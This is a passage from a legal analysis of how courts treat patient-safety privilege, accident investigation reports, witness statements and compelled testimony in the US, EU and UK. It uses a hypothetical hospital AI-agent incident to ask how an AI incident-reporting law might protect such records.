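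If a regulator asks for material that no law required when the hospital created it, the material stays privileged, and under the guidance, regulators should not demand it. The hospital can remove the material from the system if it hasn't yet been reported, look for an exception that permits disclosure, or redo the work from unprotected sources. Redoing the work is slow, but the regulator can still learn what happened.

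The guidance in effect applies a sole-purpose test to material that hospitals prepare for reporting. According to its table of examples, such material could qualify if it is not required for another purpose and the provider prepares it "solely" for a patient safety organization. The Act's definition does not include the word "solely" and refers only to material developed "for reporting".

Hospital-side lawyers immediately objected in a *Supplemental Brief* (2016) urging the Supreme Court to hear a dispute over records that state law requires. They accused the department of rewriting the privilege for the sake of litigation and warned that providers would stop taking part. The complaint is partly right, since the department acknowledged that it had changed its position on copies, which it had previously treated as privileged even when the original was gone. But its basic rule dated back to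 at least 2008, when the preamble to that year's rule, in the Federal Register (2008), stated that protected work did not excuse providers from doing similar work outside the system to meet other legal duties. Courts have since had to decide how broadly the test applies.

A cautious hospital therefore writes a plain form for the state and a separate, frank analysis for the patient safety organization. The organization can compare this analysis with errors at other hospitals and warn those hospitals, whereas the frank version of a lawyer-led inquiry doesn't reach people who can do so.

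## How courts have applied the patient-safety privilege

In December 2025 Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in a dispute over a hospital's internal reports on a patient's fall. Marietta Jones, who had liver disease, fell on the way to the bathroom in May 2022 and broke a hip. Her illness had left her in an altered mental state, so she could not remember the fall, and her medical record did not explain where or how it happened. She sued the hospital, Baptist Health Paducah, for negligence and asked for its incident reports. The hospital withheld an eight-page incident report and a frank 40-page root cause analysis.

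Most rulings on the Patient Safety Act depend on whether another law required the document, whether the hospital also used it for something else, or whether the hospital could prove its claim of privilege. *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* depended on what Kentucky law required. Justice Bisig (2025) let the hospital withhold the whole analysis but required it to hand over the incident report.

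### When state law requires the record

A Kentucky regulation requires hospitals to have effective procedures for tracking incidents. Baptist's policy on falls implemented this by requiring nurses to complete a "SAFE Report" before the end of the shift. The hospital's director of patient safety swore that staff had prepared the report for a patient safety organization and sent it there. But the director also called it a SAFE Report, and in its privilege log, the list of documents it withheld, the hospital wrote that the report's purpose was to "document the circumstances of the alleged incident". Bisig concluded that the hospital had written the report to comply with the regulation, and that sending it to a patient safety organization did not make it privileged.

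The hospital objected that the regulation mentions transfusion reactions, drug reactions and medication errors, but not falls. Bisig treated these as examples. If the hospital in the hypothetical case were in Kentucky, the nurse's report of the tenfold dose would probably be open to discovery too, since a wrong dose is a medication error.

The trial judge had also ordered Baptist to disclose the factual parts of the root cause analysis, because Jones's medical record lacked those facts. Bisig disagreed because the Act protects whole documents and makes no exception for facts, even when a plaintiff needs them. Jones could still question the staff and ask for other records. In this respect, the Act gives hospitals more protection than the self-critical analysis privilege, which covers only opinions and recommendations.

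Kentucky's court had first faced the problem eleven years earlier. Luvetta Goff died after spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in January 2011, and a surgical nurse entered a report the same day in a web-based system that academic medical centers share. The hospital wrote all its incident reports in that system, which sent them to its patient safety organization every 45 days. Goff's estate asked for the nurse's report, and the surgeons claimed the privilege.

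In *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, Justice Scott (2014) rejected the privilege claim. Kentucky required hospitals to keep incident investigation reports, so a hospital could not make that information privileged by storing it only in its evaluation system. Scott told the trial judge to read the report in private and release whatever an incident report would normally contain. Scott also corrected a lower court that had limited the privilege to "self-examining analysis", since the Act also covers some of the data behind an analysis. The lower court had relied on a Senate report about a 2003 bill that never became law.

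Justice Abramson, dissenting, agreed that the estate was entitled to the information but did not want judges searching a protected database for it. Abramson would have made the hospital produce the required report from its ordinary records, or write one if it had none.

Only three of the six justices who heard *Tibbs* accepted Scott's reasoning, so it did not bind later courts. Two years later Keller (2016), in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse*, looked for a middle ground. A man whose wife had died after laparoscopic surgery had asked for every report about her. The trial judge had protected only documents that the hospital prepared for the "sole purpose" of disclosure to a patient safety organization. The Supreme Court set that order aside and gave trial judges a procedure:

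1. The hospital must prove that it has met the state's recordkeeping and reporting rules.
2. If it does, the judge has no reason to look inside the evaluation system.
3. If it does not, the plaintiff must establish what state-required reports usually contain.
4. The judge then reads the hospital's material in private and releases information of that kind.

All seven justices agreed with the result, including the two *Tibbs* dissenters. HHS had issued its guidance on required records while the case was pending, which settled much of the disagreement. The procedure also gives hospitals a good reason to keep an ordinary incident report that plaintiffs can read, because judges then don't review the hospital's other safety records.

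Courts can rule differently when no law requires a record. Illinois's licensing department demanded that the pharmacy chain Walgreens hand over its reports of medication errors by three pharmacists. A state appeals court rejected the demand in 2012, after Walgreens swore that it had sent the reports to a patient safety organization and kept no others. In *Tibbs*, Scott distinguished that case because the Illinois court had not identified any duty that required Walgreens to make such reports.

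Florida's Supreme Court went further than Kentucky's in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), where a malpractice plaintiff requested incident reports under the state constitution. The constitution gives patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents", which include negligence that could have caused an injury but did not. The court held that the reports were not patient safety work product at all. As Judge Brasher of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc.* (2024), the Patient Safety Act leaves state recordkeeping duties in place, and the Florida court treated the patients' right of access as one of those duties.

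That reasoning is open to question, because a duty to keep a record for the state is narrower than a right for patients to read it, and Congress made the privilege apply notwithstanding state law. If more states adopted provisions like Florida's, and their courts followed *Charles*, the federal privilege would protect few reports of individual incidents. Even Kentucky's approach lets a state decide how much the privilege covers, since a loosely worded regulation and a hospital's own policy were enough to take the report on Jones's fall outside it. States that already require AI developers to report incidents could weaken a federal privilege for those reports in the same way.

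### Documents with two purposes

Tara Loux, a surgeon, lost her job at BayCare, a Florida hospital group, after making surgical errors. She sued for employment discrimination and asked for BayCare's internal files on doctors who had also made errors but kept their jobs.

BayCare uses a secure database to log each complaint that raises a safety concern about a doctor. A coordinator adds to a "quality file", which describes the event and contains an analysis and informal comments from department heads. If the concern is serious enough, the coordinator forwards it to the department that reports to a patient safety organization. Other teams use the same database for risk management and peer review. BayCare files state-required reports through Florida's portal and keeps its copies outside the database.

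A magistrate judge recommended protecting the logs and quality files. District Judge William Jung disagreed and ordered BayCare to produce them. Jung applied the sole-purpose test, which protects a document only if it serves no purpose besides reporting to a patient safety organization.

In May 2024 the Eleventh Circuit rejected that sole-purpose test. Judge Brasher found no basis for it in the Act, which protects an evaluation system's deliberations and analysis no matter how many ways a hospital uses them. The Act's exclusion for separate information depends on where and how a hospital keeps that information. HHS also said, when it explained its rule in 2008, that hospitals could use work product internally for any purpose, including discipline. Its 2016 guidance, which used the word "solely", does not have the force of law. Congress has written a sole-purpose limit into cybersecurity law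 and could have written one into this Act.

Loux argued that without the files she would struggle to find colleagues whose treatment she could compare with her own. The Eleventh Circuit had accepted a similar argument in *Adkins*, but Brasher answered that *Adkins* concerned a privilege that judges were asked to create, whereas Congress had created this one and had already weighed the burden on plaintiffs. Loux could still question the people who made the decisions. BayCare might also waive the privilege if it cited the files to argue that the other doctors had better safety records.

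The appeals court sent the case back to Jung to examine each document, rather than declaring everything in the database privileged. Jung heard new arguments, read the files in private and ruled on July 30, 2024 that the logs and quality files were privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

*BayCare*'s reading of the text is persuasive, and Brasher counted most other courts as agreeing, including Kentucky's in *Clouse*. A federal court in Kansas had protected data that a company also used in a quality program required by the state. But BayCare relied on the part of the definition that covers deliberations and analysis. A hospital that relies instead on having reported a document still has to show that it prepared the document "for reporting", and a judge could read those words more strictly. BayCare's case was also easier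 to win because it had carefully kept its state filings separate, while the hospital in *Tibbs* had no separate incident report to offer.

### What the hospital has to prove

A hospital that claims the privilege must supply the facts that justify it, usually in a sworn statement from an employee. Pennsylvania's Superior Court, a state appeals court, showed how demanding this requirement can be in *Ungurian v. Beyzman* (2020). In that case, a mother alleged that negligence during kidney stone removal had left her son permanently incapacitated, according to Katten's *New State Appellate Court Interpretation of the Patient Safety Act Privilege Protections*, an advisory from a law firm that represents hospitals. The hospital withheld five categories of documents. Lamb McErlane's *PA Superior Court Addresses Scope of PSQIA and PRPA* lists an event report, a root cause analysis and the minutes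 of the patient safety committee among them.

Presnell on Privileges' *Appellate Court Rejects PSQIA Work-Product Privilege for Hospital's Event Report* (2020) describes a case in which a hospital director swore a long affidavit about how the reports came to exist and the hospital's relationship with its patient safety organization. The court still ordered the hospital to produce the documents, noting that "courts disfavor evidentiary privileges". An affidavit, however long, must include the facts that the Act's definition calls for.

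The same court has since become more receptive to the privilege. In *Boyle v. Main Line Health* (2025), it held that analysis done within an evaluation system is privileged whether or not the hospital reports it. It applied that rule the next year in a case involving a patient who had lost a pregnancy at eighteen weeks. After the parents arranged a cremation, the hospital told them that the ashes they had received were probably those of the placenta, and that it still had the fetal remains.

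The parents sued and asked for four documents about the mistake. In *Griffin v. The Bryn Mawr Hospital*, Judge Beck (2026) held that Pennsylvania's patient-safety law protected none of them. That law covers only material "solely prepared or created" to meet the law's requirements, and only if the event involved a patient's clinical care. The mistake happened after the care had ended. The federal privilege protected three of the documents because they contained analysis, the hospital had kept them exclusively in its evaluation system, and nobody had contradicted its affidavits. The hospital had dropped its federal claim for the fourth, a report to a state safety agency.

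The hospital admitted that it had never reported the three documents to its patient safety organization. Beck held that this did not matter, and that the Act does not require a link to any particular patient's care. Losing track of tissue still bears on patient safety, because the laboratory might next time lose a sample that needs testing for cancer.

Murray (2026), dissenting in part in *Griffin*, called the hospital's description of its own documents self-serving. In Murray's view, the documents had nothing to do with patient safety, because staff had taken the remains straight to the morgue and nobody was going to test them.

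The majority's comparison with cancer samples is reasonable, since a hospital can learn from a harmless mistake. Its ruling on unreported documents is harder to reconcile with the Act's aim of getting hospitals to pool their reports. Under *Boyle* and *Griffin*, a hospital can keep its analysis privileged without sharing its findings with any other hospital. Legislators who want developers to share what they learn about AI incidents would have to make sharing a condition of the privilege.

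New York's first appellate ruling on the privilege came a month after *Griffin*, according to Wilson Elser's *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026). In that case, Richard Adams, a nursing assistant in a secure psychiatric unit, alleged that the hospital fired him for reporting unsafe conditions. He asked for his own safety report from June 2022 and a security worker's report on the incident that led to his dismissal. The trial judge read both reports in private and let the hospital withhold them.

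In *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network*, the appeals court ordered the release of two reports. Justice Corcoran (2026) found that a hospital vice president had described the reporting system in general terms without mentioning either report. Staff used the system for many kinds of events, from near misses to employee injuries, so a report's presence there was little evidence of why someone wrote it. The confidentiality notice was also little evidence, because it was printed on every form. There was no evidence that a patient safety organization had received or reviewed the two reports.

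The Corcoran court also called it "doubtful" that the Act applies to a claim under state law. This is strange, because Congress expressly barred the use of patient safety work product in state proceedings. The court did not need to decide the question, and it left open whether hospitals may use the privilege against whistleblowers.

The New York court looked for proof that the reports had reached a patient safety organization, and the Kentucky court lists actual reporting as an element of the privilege. Neither opinion discusses the HHS rule that protects a report from the date of its documented entry into the evaluation system. A state judge may therefore ignore that date when a hospital has entered a report but not yet sent it.

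Illinois courts have disagreed about what an affidavit can establish. In *Daley v. Teruel*, a 2018 Illinois Appellate Court case, a hospital refused to obey an order to produce documents and asked the trial judge to hold it in contempt so that it could appeal. The disputed material included three incident reports and a report of a relative's complaint, according to Hinshaw's *Illinois Appellate Court Ruling Clarifies Extent of Privilege*. The hospital won, and Katten points out that the plaintiff had never tried to rebut its affidavits.

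Another Illinois trial judge later applied the privilege more narrowly in *Washington v. Adventist GlenOaks Hospital*. A doctor had read an emergency patient's brain scan as normal, but a second scan nine hours later showed a blocked blood vessel. The patient had suffered a massive stroke and now needs constant care. The judge protected most of the hospital's review but ordered it to release the "quality related event" report that had started the review, calling it "just a standard incident report". The judge ordered the release even though the hospital's regional risk director had sworn that staff entered the report intending it to go to a patient safety organization eventually, and the plaintiff had not rebutted this.

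The judge relied partly on the fact that staff had written the report on the day of the event. Bisig used the same clue in Jones's case. The American Medical Association asked the appeals court to reverse, and Henry explains its objection in *Court should respect privilege tied to Quality Related Event report*. If a prompt report looks routine to a judge, hospitals have a reason to delay reports, and witnesses forget details in the meantime. The objection is sound, because the date doesn't show why someone wrote a report, and the most useful accounts are usually written early.

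### Hidden records and silent staff

Patients fear that hospitals will use the privilege to hide ordinary records, and the HHS guidance described hospitals doing this. If the hospital in Jones's case could have withheld both documents, she would have had to reconstruct the fall by questioning its employees. Hospitals also write the affidavits, and plaintiffs can seldom contradict them because they have not seen the documents.

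Hospitals and doctors answer that staff will report less if they cannot predict what a court will protect. Abramson made this argument in *Tibbs*. Post & Schell's *PA Superior Court Decision in Ungurian Reflects Ongoing Judicial Assault on Privilege*, a commentary by defense lawyers, accuses appeals courts of "systematically stripping away" protection for candid reviews. The rulings do vary, more on the first report of an event than on later analysis.

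| Case | First report of the event | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Tibbs* (Kentucky, 2014) | Usual contents of an incident report disclosed | Not at issue |
| *Daley* (Illinois, 2018) | Protected | Not at issue |
| *Ungurian* (Pennsylvania, 2020) | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| *BayCare* (federal court in Florida, 2024) | Complaint logs protected | Protected |
| *Kitchen* (Kentucky, 2025) | Disclosed | Protected |
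| *Griffin* (Pennsylvania, 2026) | Report to the state disclosed | Protected |
| *Adams* (New York, 2026) | Disclosed | Not at issue |
| *Washington* (Illinois trial court) | Disclosed | Mostly protected |

Providers reasonably object that the privilege is hard to predict. A nurse writing a report cannot know what a vice president will swear about it four years later, yet that statement may decide whether a plaintiff can read the report. But most of the uncertainty concerns documents that record what happened, and plaintiffs have the strongest claim to those. Kentucky's approach, which lets plaintiffs see incident reports but protects analyses, is probably the best of these because staff can know when they write a document whether a plaintiff may see it. It would work better if the law named the forms plaintiffs may see, instead of leaving judges to infer them from a general duty to track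 incidents.

### How hospitals lost

The law firm Katten, in advice to hospitals after *BayCare*, blames most of the defeats in published cases on lawyers who did not know how to use the Act. Katten sells that expertise, and its explanation does not fit every case. Baptist's affidavit covered every element of the privilege for the incident report, but the hospital still lost because of the kind of document it was. But several hospitals did make avoidable mistakes.

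Baptist's policy was unclear because it required a report after every fall without separating the state's record from material for the patient safety organization. According to Katten, some judges have refused the privilege because a hospital used a document for a purpose that its written policy did not list. *BayCare* weakens that objection, but a hospital can avoid it by listing the internal uses in its policy.

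An affidavit can be too general to support the privilege. In *Adams*, the vice president's affidavit described a system, but the court needed to know about two specific reports. Katten recommends a statement from someone who worked with the document and can explain how staff created, stored and used it. The hospital should attach its policies and may add screenshots of its forms. The privilege log has to agree with the statement and attachments, since Baptist's log helped the plaintiff.

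When a database takes every kind of complaint, it is hard to show why any one entry was created. BayCare also used one database for several purposes, but it kept its state filings elsewhere and could explain how each quality file fitted into its safety process. Katten warns that a hospital may also undermine its better argument by claiming that the same document is both patient safety work product and material prepared for litigation, because courts do not accept both claims.

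**No proof of reporting.** In *Tibbs*, Scott mentions earlier cases in New York and Pennsylvania that hospitals lost because they did not show that a patient safety organization had received the documents. The hospital in *Griffin* avoided this problem by basing its privilege claim on analysis instead. That argument is weaker for a first report, which may contain no analysis, so the hospital needs a dated record of sending it.

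## Keeping accident investigations out of lawsuits and prosecutions

After a serious accident, an outside investigator may write an account in addition to the company's own. The NTSB, the independent agency that hears US pilots' appeals, also investigates air crashes and publishes their causes, which a victim's family or a prosecutor needs to prove. If a similar board investigated the patient's death in the hypothetical case, it would interview the engineer, collect the agent's logs and announce a cause. A court's ability to use the interview, the logs or the board's finding would depend on the legal model the board followed.

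### The bar on the Board's reports

Rosa (2018) recounts in *Federal Accident Investigations* that the US Commerce Department, which investigated plane crashes from 1926, soon stopped publishing its findings because airlines and manufacturers objected. Officials feared that plaintiffs would use the findings to bankrupt companies and that pilots would stop talking to investigators. Then a 1931 crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne, and investigators had to retract several explanations of it. In 1934 Congress ordered the department to publish the probable cause of every fatal accident and let it subpoena witnesses, and in return barred the use of its reports in court.

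The current version, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars any part of a Board accident report from being "admitted into evidence or used" in a suit for damages over a matter in the report. The word "used" extends the bar beyond the trial. In *Knous v. United States* (2013), a Georgia federal court struck passages from a complaint that repeated the Board's findings, and refused to let the plaintiffs reword the passages to leave out the Board's name. The same year, a New Jersey court stopped an expert from giving opinions based on a Board report about a sunken fishing boat.

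The bar covers the Board's own report but not everything its investigators write. A Federal Express plane caught fire in September 1996, and the NTSB suspected a DNA synthesizer in the cargo. The machine's owner, Chiron, and its manufacturer demanded the full cargo list, partly because they feared that the Board's report would hurt them in Federal Express's lawsuit. Judge Edwards (1999), in *Chiron Corporation v. National Transportation Safety Board*, dismissed their case and called the fear unfounded, since no part of the report was admissible. Some older decisions had admitted "factual findings" from Board reports, but Edwards found that most of these findings were the work of individual investigators, mislabeled as the Board's.

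The NTSB had clarified the distinction in 1975. Under the current regulation, eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, a "Board accident report" contains the Board's determinations, including the probable cause, and is inadmissible. A "factual accident report" contains the results of an investigator's work, and the Board does not object to its use in court. Under this model, the dead patient's family could show the jury an investigator's report that the agent had skipped an approval step in March, but not the board's conclusion that the decision to release the agent caused the death.

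The distinction depends on keeping the documents separate. Rosa, a trial lawyer at the Justice Department, notes that the NTSB has begun combining the facts and the probable cause in one "final report". In 2018, a Louisiana federal court struck such a report in full, including ten pages that the NTSB would once have issued separately. The bar also depends on lawyers knowing about it. In an Arizona trial over the crash of a home-built plane, an expert told the jury he agreed with the NTSB's finding on the cause, and apparently nobody had mentioned the statute to the judge.

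Section 1154(b) applies only to suits for damages, so it does not stop a prosecutor or a regulator from using a report. It also does little about the imbalance in who takes part in an investigation. The NTSB invites companies involved in an accident because they know their own products, but it seldom invites victims. Participants must sign a statement that they are not there to prepare for litigation. A 2000 RAND study, which Rosa quotes, warned that companies facing enormous losses might still try to bias an investigation. The risk would be greater for AI, because the company that trained a model has much of the expertise on it.

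An investigation can also delay a lawsuit. When the cargo ship *El Faro* sank in a hurricane in October 2015, killing all 33 crew members, their families asked the operator for the material it had given investigators. The NTSB said nobody could release it during the investigation. A federal judge objected that the executive branch was telling the courts how to handle their cases, and the NTSB then allowed the operator to produce the material under a protective order. An AI law could avoid that dispute by stating that a company's own records stay open to discovery even after it gives copies to an investigator.

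### Cockpit recordings

Airliners must carry voice recorders, so pilots cannot choose whether a microphone captures their last words. Congress therefore gave recordings their own procedure in section 1154(a), set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*:

1. A party to a lawsuit starts with whatever parts of the transcript the NTSB has published.
2. If the party asks for more, the judge reviews the recording in private. The judge may turn to unpublished parts of the transcript only if the recording is not available.
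3. The judge may release the recording only if the party cannot get a fair trial without it.
4. A protective order must then confine the recording to that case and to people who need it. If it goes into evidence, the court must seal it.

This procedure could suit some AI records. The agent's logs from the hospital might be essential to the family's case, but they would also contain other patients' prescriptions. A judge could first check whether a published summary would be enough.

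### Promises to military witnesses

The NTSB generally puts witness interviews in a public file. The US armed forces instead promise witnesses confidentiality, and courts have recognized a privilege based on that promise.

In 1956, an Air Force B-25 crashed after taking off from Denver. Jack Machin, the only survivor, sued the propeller manufacturer and subpoenaed the Air Force's investigation report. The Air Force answered that its investigators could not compel testimony, so they relied on promising witnesses to use their statements only for flight safety. Judge Washington (1963), in *Machin v. Zuckert*, held that private witnesses' statements, any conclusions based on them, and the Air Force's policy deliberations were privileged. The findings of the mechanics who examined the wreckage were not privileged, because the prospect of a lawsuit would not inhibit their work.

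The Air Force then offered Machin the mechanics' reports with every opinion deleted. The court rejected this offer, ruling that Machin could also have any mechanic's opinion that the propeller was defective, and that a judge had to decide which passages were privileged. The *Machin* privilege depends on whether someone spoke because of a promise of confidentiality, so it can protect a witness's plain statement of fact, unlike the self-critical analysis privilege, which protects opinions but not facts.

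The U.S. Supreme Court extended the protection to FOIA requests in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984). Captain Richard Hoover was severely injured in 1973 when he ejected from a fighter, and he sued the companies responsible for the ejection equipment. The companies wanted the statements that Hoover and the airman who maintained his parachute had given to safety investigators. Because *Machin* protected those statements from discovery, the companies requested them under FOIA. The Court unanimously ruled against the companies under Exemption 5, which covers internal government documents that a litigant could not normally obtain through discovery. It reasoned that otherwise anyone could use FOIA to get around a privilege.

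The companies still had plenty of evidence, because the Air Force had investigated Hoover's accident twice. A "collateral" investigation took sworn testimony for use in lawsuits and discipline, and its record was public. A separate safety investigation took unsworn statements in confidence. Running two investigations costs more and makes witnesses give their accounts twice, but it gives courts evidence without breaking the promise of confidentiality. Congress has also barred military investigators' opinions on the cause of an aircraft accident from both civil and criminal proceedings, which goes further than section 1154(b).

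A military-style privilege would be the most useful of the American protections for the engineer. It would cover an interview in which the engineer admitted the decision not to delay the release, but not the two-page report, which the engineer wrote before any investigator had promised anything.

### Annex 13 and the European rule

Most countries follow the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a treaty signed in Chicago in 1944. Under its Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. Paragraph 5.12 lists records that a country should not release for purposes other than accident investigation, including witness statements, cockpit recordings, medical information and investigators' opinions. A country may still release them if the responsible authority decides that disclosure "outweighs the adverse domestic and international impact" on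 that investigation or future ones.

EU Regulation 996/2010, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, contains a similar test. Article 14 reserves witness statements, witnesses' identities, investigators' drafts and cockpit recordings for safety investigations. Other material, such as communications between people who operated the aircraft, may also be used for other work to improve aviation safety. A court or other competent authority can order disclosure if the benefits outweigh the harm to investigations, but only of data "strictly necessary" for the purpose. Member states may narrow this exception.

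A balancing test lets a judge respond to unforeseen facts, but it leaves witnesses with the uncertainty that the US Supreme Court objected to in *Jaffee*. The British cases show that judges applying such a test can still provide a good deal of certainty.

### Two British rulings

On May 15, 2011, Orlando Rogers died when a 1940 Tiger Moth biplane crashed. The pilot, Scott Hoyle, survived. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), Britain's counterpart to the NTSB, reported that Hoyle had flown a loop too low to recover from the spin that followed. Rogers's mother and sister sued Hoyle and relied on the report. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt admitted the report as evidence, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision in 2014.

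In *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers*, Lord Justice Clarke (2014) pointed out that the accident investigation report was a public document, unlike the records behind it. British law protected those records but had no provision keeping the report out of court. According to CMS, a law firm, the court saw obvious value in an account by experts who had gathered evidence promptly and had no reason to favor either side. Objections to unnamed authors and secondhand evidence affected only how much weight a judge should give the report.

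The government and the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade body, warned that witnesses would become less candid. The court answered that claimants had long used AAIB reports to build their cases, with no apparent harm to the AAIB's work. It also noted that many families cannot pay for their own investigation. HFW, which represented the airline body, notes in *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014) that the government could change the rule by regulation, as it had already done for accidents at sea.

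The second case concerned the underlying records. On August 22, 2015, a Hawker Hunter jet flown by Andrew Hill crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, killing eleven people. The police asked the High Court for Hill's statements to the AAIB, film from cockpit cameras, and the results of later tests. In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport*, Judge Singh (2016) applied the balancing test and released only the film.

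Singh found it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly order disclosure of statements to the AAIB. Disclosure would discourage witnesses from speaking candidly, and it would be unfair because the AAIB can compel answers and does not clearly warn witnesses, as the police must. The police could also interview Hill themselves, and had done so. The film was different because Hill had no duty to make it and the cameras were there for leisure and commercial reasons. Singh was not persuaded that disclosing it would stop pilots from installing cameras.

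The same reasoning would protect the engineer's interview but leave most of an AI developer's logs open to the police, since developers keep those logs to run and improve their products. If a law required developers to keep special logs for investigators, the argument for protecting them would be stronger, because they would resemble a mandatory flight recorder.

Singh called the deterrent effect on witnesses "serious and obvious" without citing data. His judgment also mentions a 2010 Canadian damages case in which an appeals court allowed the release of a cockpit recording and noted that nobody had given the trial judge evidence of a chilling effect. There is little evidence about witnesses' behavior to support either the fear that they will stay silent or the Court of Appeal's confidence in *Rogers* that they won't.

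In later Shoreham rulings, disclosing protected material for one purpose did not make it available for others. The High Court refused to give the BBC a copy of the film in January 2019, partly because nobody could control the footage once it was on the internet, according to 1COR's *David Manknell acts for the AAIB in High Court refusal* (2019). In 2022 the court held that a coroner could not use protected material even though it had been made public at the criminal trial, according to UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation*.

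### A safe space for health investigations

England has extended the aviation approach to medicine. The Health and Care Act 2022 created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which began work in October 2023. It investigates incidents that have or may have implications for patient safety, so it can examine near misses. It does not assess blame or liability.

The Act's "safe space" covers information, documents and other items that the body holds for an investigation and that are not already public. The body may not disclose them except in certain cases, such as a serious and continuing risk to patients. Unlawful disclosure is a crime. Anyone else who wants the material must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm disclosure would do to investigations and patient safety. An early version of the bill gave coroners easier access, but Parliament removed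 that provision after critics argued that it would make staff distrust the safe space.

The Act also departs from *Rogers* by making the body's final reports inadmissible in proceedings over civil or criminal liability, and in employment and professional disciplinary cases, unless the High Court orders otherwise. The safe space does not cover a hospital's own records, just as the US patient-safety privilege does not cover a patient's chart.

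If an English hospital had used the AI agent, the safe space would cover the body's interviews with both the nurse and the engineer. This is an advantage over the US Patient Safety Act, which would not cover the developer's own report. The table compares the four models.

| What a court might receive | NTSB | US military | English air accidents | English health investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
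| The finding on cause, in a damages suit | Barred | Barred | Admissible | Barred unless the High Court allows it |
| The finding on cause, in a prosecution | Section 1154 does not bar it | Barred | *Rogers* concerned only civil claims | Barred unless the High Court allows it |
| An investigator's factual findings | Admissible in a separate factual report | Usually released | Admissible with the report | Barred with the report |
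| A witness's statement | Usually public | Privileged if confidential | High Court order needed | High Court order normally needed |

After a civil air crash, American law keeps the investigators' conclusions out of lawsuits but allows their interviews to be published. English law protects the interviews instead and lets courts see the conclusions. The English approach makes more sense for encouraging people to speak, because an engineer has more to fear from their own words than from a board's opinion. The American rule is meant to keep juries from deferring to an official verdict that neither side can cross-examine.

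### When prosecutors bring charges

None of these rules prevents a prosecution built on other evidence. On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had packed oxygen generators for shipment without the required safety caps. Federal prosecutors charged the company and three of its employees. The charges included false entries on maintenance work cards, which existed before the crash investigation began.

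In December 1999 a jury acquitted the two employees who stood trial (the third had fled) but convicted SabreTech on eight counts of causing hazardous material to travel by air and one of failing to train its staff. The judge fined the company $2 million and ordered it to pay $9 million in restitution. In 2001 the Eleventh Circuit overturned the eight transport convictions because the government had relied on regulations issued under a different statute from the one that defined the crime. The training conviction stood, and the penalty fell to a $500,000 fine and probation. Florida had also charged SabreTech with murder and manslaughter, but dropped those charges when the company pleaded no contest to a hazardous-waste offense.

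The Concorde case took longer. On July 25, 2000, an Air France Concorde ran over a metal strip on a Paris runway, caught fire and crashed, killing 113 people. The strip had fallen from a Continental Airlines plane. In 2010 a French court convicted Continental and one of its mechanics, John Taylor, of involuntary manslaughter. It fined the airline €200,000 and gave Taylor a suspended prison sentence. An appeals court cleared them both of criminal responsibility in November 2012, more than twelve years after the crash, but still required Continental to pay Air France about €1 million.

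According to a 2022 High Court judgment, prosecutors charged Hill with eleven counts of gross negligence manslaughter after the Shoreham crash. A jury acquitted him in March 2019.

Few of the charges in these cases ended in a lasting conviction. But Taylor spent years as a defendant over a repair, and an engineer deciding whether to talk to an investigator would consider that as well as the final verdict. Still, a rule that prevented any prosecution would be hard to defend to the families of the 110 people who died after SabreTech's staff signed for safety caps that nobody had fitted. It is more reasonable to restrict the use of what people tell investigators and leave prosecutors free to prove a crime with other evidence.

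### Compelled answers and the Fifth Amendment

The US Constitution already imposes a restriction of that kind for individuals. The government can override a person's Fifth Amendment right to stay silent only by granting immunity. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court decided how much immunity the government must grant.

Two witnesses had refused to answer a grand jury's questions despite an offer of immunity. They argued that the government had to promise never to prosecute them for the events in question, a protection known as transactional immunity. The Court held that a narrower promise was enough if it included both use immunity, which prevents prosecutors from introducing the compelled testimony, and derivative-use immunity, which excludes evidence prosecutors find because of that testimony. Prosecutors may still bring a case if they prove that all their evidence came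 from a "wholly independent" source.

*Kastigar* therefore requires the government to prove that its evidence came from a source independent of the compelled testimony. Suppose an investigator compels the engineer to describe the March test under a grant of immunity. A prosecutor could use the test logs against the engineer if he had copied them a week earlier, but not if he learned of the test from the interview. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that only the government knows how it found its evidence, so a defendant can rarely disprove its account.

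The burden can nevertheless defeat a prosecution. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on television under immunity in 1987. A jury later convicted him of three crimes on other evidence. The D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside in 1990 because the trial judge had not established that witnesses were unaffected by hearing his testimony. The prosecutor dropped the case the next year. The more widely an agency circulates a compelled safety report so that others can learn from it, the harder it becomes for prosecutors to prove that their later evidence is independent of it.

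A law can sometimes require people to report without triggering the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that made drivers stop after an accident and give their names, without limiting how prosecutors could use the information. Four justices reasoned that the law regulated all drivers and did not single out suspected criminals. An engineer's account of what went wrong and who knew reveals much more than a name, so *Byers* does not settle whether a law could compel such an account without granting immunity. A private employer can usually demand the same account and dismiss an engineer who refuses, because the Fifth Amendment restrains only the government.

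Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the US Supreme Court reasoned that a state creates a corporation and grants it special powers, so the government may inspect how the corporation uses them. People who keep a corporation's records can't use their own privilege to withhold them either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president of two small companies had to hand over the companies' records even though doing so might incriminate him. The government could not tell a jury that he personally had produced the records, but it could use their contents.

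Unless another privilege applied, the AI developer would therefore have to give the engineer's two pages to a grand jury, and the Fifth Amendment would not prevent prosecutors from using them against the company. The engineer could not block the request either, because the report is a company record that the engineer wrote voluntarily. Congress can require developers to report incidents without offering them immunity, so any bar on using those reports to prosecute the developer would have to come from the statute.

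## How cybersecurity law combines the protections

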